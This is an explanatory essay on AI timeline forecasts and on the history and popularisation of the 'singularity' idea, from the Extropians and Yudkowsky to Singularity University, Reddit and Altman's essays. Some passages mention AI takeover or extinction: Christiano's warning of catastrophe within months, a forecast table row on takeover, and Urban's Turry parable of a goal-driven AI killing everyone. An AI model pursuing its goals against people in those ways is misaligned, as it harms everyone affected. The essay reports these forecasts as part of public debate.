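Daniel Kokotajlo had an unusually good record when he began work on AI 2027, the best-known recent forecast. In 2021 he had published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, was helping Kokotajlo with AI 2027, so he was not an impartial judge.

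Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the authors' estimates were already later than 2027 when they published. They had chosen the single most likely year, which many readers took for the expected date. The most likely year can fall well before the median when a forecaster also gives some weight to dates decades away.

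Many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would now probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) reported the model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

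In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
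| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group used the grade to calculate new dates. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the whole period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

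The figure of 65% depends on the weighting. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives an average of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace shown in a graph produced by the group's actual model. The scenario's estimate of how much AI was helping researchers also scored badly. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a reply below the post that its starting estimate had been too high because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI's help did grow during 2025, but from a lower base than the scenario had assumed.

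The dates soon moved back toward the present. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that time horizons double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

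The second change was a judgement, with little evidence to base it on. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They began using programmers' productivity gains and company revenue as well, and their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

### The forecasts of November 2026

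METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

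They now date a "superhuman AI researcher". This is the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. In November all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They reached this date by several routes:

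- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

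The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods draw heavily on evidence from one company. The February date also comes from the small minority of runs that happened to fit, and the authors had not worked out why the rest went wrong. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but that these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Other forecasters also revised their dates that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people should have moved their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves been describing the acceleration. He also warned that some people were now overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophe or the overthrow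 of a government within six months. The magazine called such dates outliers even among the people most worried about AI, most of whom expected extreme risks in a few years.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil still expects it to take longer, and gave his estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November.

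| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
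| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Several of these estimates are compatible. Christiano is describing a danger rather than giving his most likely date, so someone could share his concern and still expect full automation much later. But differing definitions explain only some of the gaps between forecasts. Lifland's team puts the chance of AI outperforming top experts before 2028 at 35% or more, while Erdil puts the chance of something similar at only about 20%, even with an extra year. They disagree about whether faster AI research will keep accelerating.

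### Too early, too late or too vague?

A simple count of failed dates is misleading because, until human-level AI arrives, it can include only forecasts that were too early. All 15 failures in Armstrong and Sotala's data had to be of this kind, since no forecast can yet be shown to have been too late. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the superforecasters and most of the researchers surveyed since 2012 will have predicted it too late, some by decades.

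Predictions about smaller steps are fairer evidence because they can miss in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to forecast that year's results. Respondents were too optimistic about the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which they expected to reach 88% by the end of 2025 but which reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, forecasting only about half of what the companies earned.

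Some forecasts fail because it is unclear what would count as success. For more than a tenth of Kurzweil's statements for 2009, the volunteers could not decide whether they had come true. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu (2022) compared the records of several futurists and found that those with poor records relied on one big idea and never seriously examined their past errors. They picked out a few successes or near-successes to promote their next predictions.

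Careful grading does not always settle whether a forecast was right. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight major predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

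Anthropic's forecast is close to its deadline. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make this description more precise before judging the forecast, and expressed doubt that AI would meet it in time.

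## How did the idea reach a mass audience?

In the early 1990s, a few hundred futurists discussed the singularity on an email list. By late 2026, the Reddit forum named after it had about four million members. The first activists wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible, but some of them later concluded that it might kill everyone. A business school used the word in naming its courses for executives. Kurzweil's books and the publicity around them reached the general public, but most of the forum's members joined after the release of ChatGPT. By then, many researchers who still made the argument had stopped using the word.

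### A few hundred Extropians

Max More and Tom Morrow, two graduate students, founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Its readers called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their interests included freezing the dead for later revival, molecular machines, copying minds into computers, and free markets. The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" Many Extropians took new names, including More, who was born Max O'Connor.

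According to *The Subculture*, an online history, the movement grew from only a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around the time More and Morrow set up the Extropy Institute in 1990. The institute's email list, which A Medley of Potpourri (2019) dates to 1991, was more influential than its small membership would suggest. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all took part. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge whether people could understand minds far beyond their own. More recalled in Roots of Progress, a newsletter, that the novelist Charles Stross credited years of reading the list for the ideas in *Accelerando*, a 2005 novel about a family living through a singularity.

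The Extropians saw the singularity as one exciting prospect among many. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* gives 2035 as the most common guess for its date. The supporting calculation assumes that a brain handles 10¹⁷ bits per second. In 1998, a hundred personal computers, which cost about as much as hiring one engineer, could handle 2 × 10¹², about a fifty-thousandth of that. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the gap would close in about 32 years, in 2030. The FAQ does not explain why the most common guess is five years later.

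### From belief to activism

In 1991 an Extropian called Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In 1996, when Yudkowsky was 17, he advised other list members to avoid the word "Extropian" when publicizing the idea. A member posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted his reason: "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon." Yudkowsky later asked Plus for the rights to "Singularitarian" and, as the Alignment Forum quotes him, redefined it "to involve activism".

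In April 1999, Yudkowsky started a separate email list for activists. He wrote in the announcement that Singularitarians wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible" (Yudkowsky, 1999). He repeated three complaints about the Extropians' list: too little practical discussion, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. New members needed his approval, but he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. He allowed only brief remarks on ethics and banned discussion of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members who wanted to discuss such questions had to go back to the Extropians' list.

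In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010, and preferably 2005, as a deadline for the singularity rather than a forecast. He thought that nanotechnological weapons might soon destroy humanity, and that only a superintelligence could reliably prevent this. Programmers would therefore have to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, before anyone built the weapons. He expected this to require a whole industry working on shared, open code.

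Yudkowsky's plan also covered publicity. He wanted to persuade programmers and internet millionaires, but preferred that politicians and the general public take no interest, ideally with "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He doubted that this would work, because he thought the idea was so powerful that someone else would spread it. He also expected the money to come mainly from Silicon Valley millionaires, and he was right about both.

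In February 2000, Yudkowsky opened another email list, SL4. The name is short for "shock level four", the top level of his scale for how strange future technologies seem. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by a former member, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians' list where AGI became the main topic. That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

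### Why the institute began to warn people

Yudkowsky's plan depended on superintelligent machines being benevolent. If great intelligence leads to good values, people can trust the first superintelligence to protect them, and every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. But a machine might be extremely good at achieving goals that benefit no one. In that case, hurrying makes things worse, because the developers who finish first are likely to be those who spent the least time on the machine's values.

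Yudkowsky moved from the first view to the second between 2000 and 2003, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had already seen human extinction as a serious danger but had expected AI to prevent it, and now AI was the danger he worried about most. He still believed in an intelligence explosion, which made the problem more urgent because people might have only one chance to get the first machine's goals right.

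The institute's official purpose changed more gradually:

| From | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a "Friendly", self-improving AI |
| 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, build a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

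The institute used the word "Friendly" from the start, so it never officially favoured speed regardless of risk. But in 2000 its whole purpose was to build the machine. By 2013 building one was the last of its four tasks, after research, raising awareness and giving advice, and was to be done only "as necessary".

### The Singularity Summits

The institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. By 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had matched up to $100,000 in donations and joined its board of advisors. With Thiel and Kurzweil, the institute then created the Singularity Summit, a conference held every year from 2006 to 2012. The first was a free one-day event at Stanford University with about 1,800 seats, according to an event listing by michaelroyames. By 2009 the Summit had moved to New York, where Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended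 and a weekend ticket cost $498.

Kurzweil was the main attraction. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the host introduced him as the reason everyone was there, though an attempt at a standing ovation failed. His presence also blurred the meaning of "singularity". The Singularity Institute's press release for the first event, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), combines the intelligence explosion with Kurzweil's accelerating change, describing the singularity as the creation of superintelligence "as technology accelerates over the coming decades". At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky separated these ideas in a talk on the three schools he also described in his post that year.

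Not all the speakers agreed with the organizers. The programmes listed on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page include sceptics such as Hofstadter, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the science writer John Horgan. In 2007 Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period, not an event. The same year the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", which would have put the singularity in 2016. By 2012 the talks covered a much broader range of subjects. The psychologist Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence, and the science writer Carl Zimmer spoke about viruses.

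The Summits drew only a few hundred people, but some of them were unusually influential. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to a note on LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing for the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Summits therefore probably did more to connect researchers with investors than to persuade the public.

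In December 2012, the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organization. As part of the deal, it agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) also gave a second reason for the change, which was that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". It wanted to hire such people because it was giving up what it called "movement-building" for technical research. A commenter on the announcement, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, welcomed the change because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

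### Singularity University

Diamandis, the X Prize founder, started Singularity University with Kurzweil in 2008. He said the idea came from *The Singularity Is Near*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). The school was never an accredited university, and it rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. NASA's launch announcement (2009) listed the centre's director, Pete Worden, among the founders, but NASA later clarified that he had only hosted the founding conference and offered advice. *NASA Ames helps Singularity University get off the ground* reports that Google gave $250,000 and several other sponsors gave at least $100,000 each.

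The main course was a nine-week summer programme in which graduate students looked for ways to use new technology against problems such as hunger and disease. It drew 1,200 applications for the first 40 places, according to AVNetwork's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems*, which quotes Bloomberg. Students covered ten fields, including finance, energy and space. AI, robotics and cognitive computing together made up one field.

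People interpreted Singularity University's name differently. *The Singularity University is launched with backing from NASA and Google* (2009), a news report, describes a school that would prepare scientists for machines smarter than people. Bloomberg explained the name as the idea that people will merge with machines. The school's own launch post (Singularity University, 2009) instead emphasized "exponentially advancing technologies" and humanity's grand challenges, which a student could accept without considering whether a superintelligence was coming.

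The school offered business courses in its first announcement, including a three-day programme for chief executives and a ten-day one for managers. The balance later shifted towards these courses as the school became a for-profit company and suspended the summer programme in 2017. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University has lost Google funding* (2018) reported that the school had also dismissed 14 of about 170 staff and had faced allegations of sexual assault, fraud and discrimination. Vivek Wadhwa, who had run the faculty until 2013, said that it had "lost its soul" and become "a moneymaking corporation". The chief executive, Rob Nail (2018), disputed parts of the article, writing that Google had reduced its support for the programme rather than ended it, and that the school had already decided to redesign the course. He left in November 2019, amid further job cuts.

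Organizers still use the word to sell business events and courses, despite those troubles. In October 2026, a Singularity Summit in Johannesburg offered two days on AI, leadership, investment and the future of cities, in partnership with the insurer Old Mutual. Mail & Guardian's *Singularity Summit South Africa 2026 unveils full programme* (2026), a promotional article, quotes an organizer as saying business leaders now ask where to invest and how to prepare their staff. The same organizers sell a 12-month executive course that teaches managers to apply "exponential thinking", according to Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership*.

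This use nearly reverses the original idea. Vinge thought people would be unable to foresee or control what came after the singularity, but an executive course makes sense only if managers can prepare for the future and profit from it. "Exponential" is also a weaker claim than "singularity", since computing had improved exponentially for decades without a singularity.

### A magazine cover, films and a blog

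In February 2011, *Time* put the singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The magazine then sold more than three million copies a week in the United States. Lev Grossman, who wrote the article, had attended the previous year's Summit and called the singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". Kurzweil had based 2045 on a calculation about computing capacity, and he expected medicine to begin extending lives indefinitely well before then. The article was careful, but its cover led millions of people who never read Kurzweil's book to see 2045 as a deadline for immortality.

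Several documentaries also featured Kurzweil. *Transcendent Man*, first shown in 2009, follows him on a lecture tour and dwells on his hope of bringing back his dead father. He also co-directed a film of *The Singularity Is Near*, which mixes interviews with a story about an artificial woman. Neither film had a wide cinema release.

Hollywood reached far more people. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which outgrows him and leaves. In *Transcendence* (2014), Johnny Depp plays a scientist who mentions the singularity by name and whose colleagues copy his mind into a computer. The film lost money but took in about $103 million worldwide, which at ordinary ticket prices means more than ten million viewers. It also gave Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an occasion to discuss the idea in *The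 Independent* in May 2014. They wrote that dismissing superintelligent machines as mere science fiction could be the worst mistake in history, and cited both Good and Vinge.

The most effective popular explanation was probably *The AI Revolution*, two very long illustrated essays that Tim Urban published on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. The first begins with Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change. Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone from the past equally badly, that man would have to go back to before the first cities, because 1500 would be too recent. Urban then explains how AI might advance from narrow tasks to human-level ability and from there, perhaps within hours, to superintelligence.

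The second essay discusses Bostrom's work on the dangers. Its main example is Turry, a machine built by a small company to handwrite greeting cards. Turry becomes superintelligent without changing its goal, kills everyone and covers the planet with handwritten notes. The essays combined two lines of thought that had been separating for a decade, Kurzweil's optimism and the institute's warnings, and presented immortality and extinction as the two likely outcomes. Urban took the date for human-level AI from Müller and Bostrom's survey and put superintelligence about twenty years later, around 2060. Elon Musk recommended the essays on Twitter.

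### Reddit

The Reddit forum r/singularity was created in 2008 and stayed small through the years of the *Time* cover, the films and Urban's essays. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* lists how many people joined each year.

| Year | New members |
|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 37,000 in total |
| 2019 | 17,000 |
| 2020 | 33,000 |
| 2021 | 42,000 |
| 2022 | No figure |
| 2023 | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 1.8 million |
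| 2025 | 342,000 |
| 2026, to November | 223,000 |

These numbers already add up to slightly more than the total of about 4.0 million, so the figure for 2023 probably includes people who joined in 2022. More than four-fifths of the members joined in 2023 and 2024, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People seem to have become interested in the singularity through using a chatbot rather than through arguments based on growth curves.

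Membership is a poor measure of belief, though. Joining takes one click, Reddit recommends forums to new users, and people who lose interest often never leave. The number of new members also fell by four-fifths between 2024 and 2025, although AI continued to improve quickly. In September 2026, 39,000 people joined, about twice as many as in a typical month that year, but the monthly average in 2024 was 150,000. Many posts have little to do with Vinge or Kurzweil. Recent examples listed by the Hive Index include AI company news, jokes about Nvidia's chief executive, and a complaint about a falling share price.

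A broader forum, r/Futurology, grew earlier and became larger. It began in 2011 and had more than 20 million members by the mid-2020s. Much of that growth reflects Reddit's own, because in 2014 Reddit made r/Futurology a default forum, which new users joined automatically. Its users discuss subjects such as clean energy and space travel as well as AI, and many have probably never thought about a singularity.

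### Why researchers changed their vocabulary

As the public audience grew, researchers working on the same questions increasingly avoided the word "singularity", partly because it was ambiguous. Sandberg had counted nine meanings by 2009, and magazine covers and business courses added others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people had used the word in too many senses and that it had acquired utopian associations, so he would use more precise terms. Urban told readers of his essays that many AI thinkers had stopped using the word and that he would mostly avoid it too, although the essays were about the same idea.

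The other reason was reputation, since a researcher who wanted a university post or a grant had little to gain from a word that people associated with immortality and Kurzweil. MIRI had found the same unease in its market research. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace's team, also avoided the word in their surveys. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which researchers could predict without aligning themselves with a movement.

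The change is visible in the institute's own work. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one process, though they preferred the first. They also recommended ways to keep the process under control.

Three terms have largely replaced "singularity". "AGI" became popular after Goertzel, at Legg's suggestion, used "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book published in 2007. It refers to an ability that a company can try to build. The others are "superintelligence" and "timelines", meaning estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, usually given as probabilities. Separate terms let someone say that they expect AGI by 2030 but doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow, which is hard to express if "singularity" covers both.

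The new terms are not always clearer. Metaculus, for example, has two different tests for general AI. Much of the original argument also remains under the new names. When the AI Futures Project estimates the date of a "superhuman AI researcher" and then works out how fast such researchers would improve AI, it follows Good's reasoning from the 1960s, but with a narrower and more testable first step. Most researchers left out Kurzweil's smooth law of progress and the promise that people would merge with their machines.

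## Why did people in the 2020s come to see the present as "pre-singularity"?

AI improved faster than most people had expected, and from late 2022 anyone could see this by talking to a chatbot. Some of them described what they saw with an existing term, "the singularity", which AI companies had good reasons to spread. A few prominent people then used a looser definition that placed the singularity in the present instead of the near future.

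### The word and its equivalents

"Pre-singularity" itself seems to have been rare. Nobody appears to have published a count of posts or searches that use it, so any claim about its popularity would be a guess. People who held the view usually chose other words:

| Date | Who | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker | "most important century" |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "near the singularity" |
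| June 2025 | Altman | "past the event horizon" |
| January 2026 | Scott Alexander | "the last few years of the human era" |
| By August 2026 | Demis Hassabis | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" |

Hassabis's phrase comes from Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which reported that he was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to focus on AGI. An opinion article in Fair Observer the same year had a section titled "The countdown towards the end".

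Taken literally, Altman's phrase "past the event horizon" describes a time before the singularity. The event horizon is the outer boundary of a black hole and the singularity lies at its centre, so a traveller who has crossed the horizon has not yet reached the singularity but can no longer avoid it. In 2026 Altman and Elon Musk went further and said that people were already in the singularity.

### Karnofsky's special century

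Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, set out the view more than a year before ChatGPT. On 30 June 2021, in the roadmap to his *"Most important century"* series, he announced blog posts arguing that we live in the most important century of all time (Karnofsky 2021). He summarized the argument in *The "most important century" blog post series*.

Karnofsky began with the idea that advanced technology might one day let a civilization spread across the galaxy, perhaps by running conscious "digital people" as software. Many readers would accept this as possible but thousands of years away. He replied that even if the expansion began 100,000 years from now, everyone alive today would still belong to the tiny fraction of the galaxy's history in which it goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. Anyone who expects the expansion already believes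 something very strange about the present, so strangeness is a poor reason to reject an early date. This argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks people will never leave the solar system.

He also argued that economic growth can't continue at its present rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to support it. At 2% a year, output would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ in that time, and the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. The present rate must therefore be brief by historical standards. But growth could slow at any point in those 10,000 years, so this argument does not single out the twenty-first century.

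Karnofsky's argument that this century is special, and not just the wider era, depends on his forecast about AI. He called the technology PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It would restore the old loop in which resources supported more people, whose ideas produced more resources, with AI systems taking the place of the extra people. He thought someone would more likely than not build it this century. His main evidence was that no AI model had yet used even 1% as much computation as a human brain, and that models of that size would soon become affordable.

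Karnofsky compared humanity to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway while they discuss how to arrange their seatbelts. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he used the image of a rocket that had taken off five seconds earlier. He named no year for the change and used "singularity" only for the infinite growth in economists' models. He asked readers to stay vigilant rather than rush to act, because he felt nobody yet knew which actions would help.

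### From ChatGPT to "The Gentle Singularity"

ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *The Singularity Is Not Near—It's Already Here* (2026). In May 2023, a commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* (2023) described giving up on having a reasonable idea of what to expect from life and instead "hanging on and enjoying the ride". That month, 300 entrepreneurs, investors and journalists crowded into a San Francisco social club to talk about AI, on a night that "had the feel of a religious revival", according to Bloomberg's *AI Has Silicon Valley on Another Manic Quest to Change the World* (2023).

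In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* described the idea as "having a new moment" but noted that such debates come in waves. It rated the threat as minimal because experts could not say where AI would be in a month, let alone when a singularity would occur.

Streitfeld (2023), in *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here*, a *New York Times* report from the same month, found people on both sides. Jerry Kaplan, a veteran AI entrepreneur, had doubted self-driving cars and cryptocurrency, but chatbots convinced him. He thought they were at least "a" singularity, if not "the" singularity, meaning a technical step that would speed up much of art and science. Critics answered that chatbots fell far short of the vast intelligence forecasters had promised. Three Stanford researchers argued that the sudden new abilities people saw in larger models were an illusion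 caused by measurement errors.

Altman moved the discussion from whether the singularity would happen to when. On 4 January 2025 he posted a six-word story on X, "near the singularity; unclear which side". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) reports that a few minutes later he said the story could be about either the simulation hypothesis, the idea that people live inside a computer simulation, or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in AI's takeoff happens. Rumours then spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Altman tried to calm them two weeks later.

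In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He said that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, and that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with them. AI tools were also helping people build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027.

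Altman also thought the change would feel manageable. He wrote that people amazed by AI writing a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel, and in this way "wonders become routine". He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Exponential progress, he wrote, always looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back, although it is one smooth curve.

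This is true at every point on an exponential curve. Someone could have written it in 1990, so it gives no reason to put the event horizon in 2025. Kelly had made the same complaint about Kurzweil's milestone chart. Altman's remark about AI research gives a better reason, because AI tools had only recently begun to speed up that research.

Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate about the essay on social media and suggested that new research might prove Altman right. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his views, but criticized him for trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

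### Savings, careers and friendships

Some people who accepted the view changed how they lived and described the changes on forums. They were a small, self-selected group, so their posts show how the belief can affect people but not how often it does.

*Dying with Whimsy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a feeling that AI will radically transform the world within one to four years, and puts the chance of catastrophe at about even. Its writer had believed in delaying gratification and saving hard to retire early, but now thought this a waste of what might be a short life. The post advises readers to spend money on things that improve their lives, travel, sing karaoke and wear the cat ears they always wanted, but to avoid physical danger in case things turn out well.

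According to a footnote, the one-to-four-year range has only about a 50% chance of being right, and the change could plausibly take some ten years longer. A person who spends a retirement fund because of that forecast therefore has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Going on a trip does little harm if the forecast fails, but having no savings at sixty could do a great deal.

Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, reached the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs. She describes a Fast World, which has only a few years left, and a Slow World, in which time feels indefinite. She can bear the Fast World for minutes or hours at a time. She argues that people working on the risks of AI should enter it for their work but not live in it.

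Her main reason is her relationships with other people. To be happy for a friend who gets engaged, she has to imagine the couple's next few decades, and to grieve properly for someone, she has to imagine many years without them. Privately counting down to the singularity would weaken both feelings. She also noticed that believers can come to pity anyone who studies computer science or makes a ten-year career plan, and she dislikes this pity even if the believers are right. Finally, people who think every chance is among their last may spend money or drink in ways they later regret. She admits that living in the Slow World is a form of denial, but she prefers it.

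Her advice keeps open the plans that would be useful if AI takes longer than expected, a practical advantage she mentions only briefly.

### The "permanent underclass"

Other people responded by trying to get rich quickly. They feared they had only a few years left to do so, because once AI could do nearly all paid work, nobody would be able to earn a fortune by working. Owners of companies and shares would keep their wealth and pass it on, while everyone else would belong to a "permanent underclass".

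Scott Alexander mocked the idea in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as a recording on 23 January 2026. He observed that those spreading it were well-off people in Silicon Valley who worried that they would not become oligarchs.

Alexander thought AI was much more likely to destroy everyone, making money useless, or to create so much wealth that nobody is poor, than to lead to rule by oligarchs. He saw only a "tiny shoreline" between those two outcomes where a few people capture everything. Even then, he wrote, one of those people might be Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander's worst case was owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

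He suggested that people use the remaining years to do something memorable. If humanity fills millions of galaxies, countless historians will study the few billion people who lived at the start. His example was St Veronica, who wiped Jesus's face with a cloth and whom people have honoured ever since, while everyone has forgotten Jerusalem's richest olive merchant. (The Gospels do not mention Veronica, so she may owe her fame to later storytellers rather than to any act of kindness.)

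For the fear to come true, AI must replace almost all labour, stay under human control, leave property rights intact, and make its owners rich without governments or donors redistributing much of the gain. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. They are not really independent, but Alexander is right that the forecast holds in fewer scenarios than it seems to.

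His reassurance about the remaining cases is weaker, because it relies on a few people staying generous when nobody else would have any power over them. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive such an event at all, though both the fear and the joke assume they would. If they didn't, OpenAI shares would neither buy a galaxy nor protect their owner from poverty. Alexander also says little about the years before any great abundance. Someone who loses a job in 2028 and has to wait a decade for cheap robots to lower the cost of living would benefit from some savings.

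One belief about dates thus persuaded some people to spend their savings and others to chase a fortune.

### Weighing five explanations

There are at least five explanations for why this view spread when it did. They can all be partly true, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| AI advanced quickly | Belief follows results in both directions, even among people with nothing to gain |
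| Old dates came close | Interest grows as the dates approach, whatever AI does |
| Companies and investors gained | Mostly sellers make the claim, especially when they need money |
| The definition became looser | Forecasts stay put when the definition does |
| The story follows an apocalyptic pattern | Believers keep the story when dates fail and ignore contrary results |

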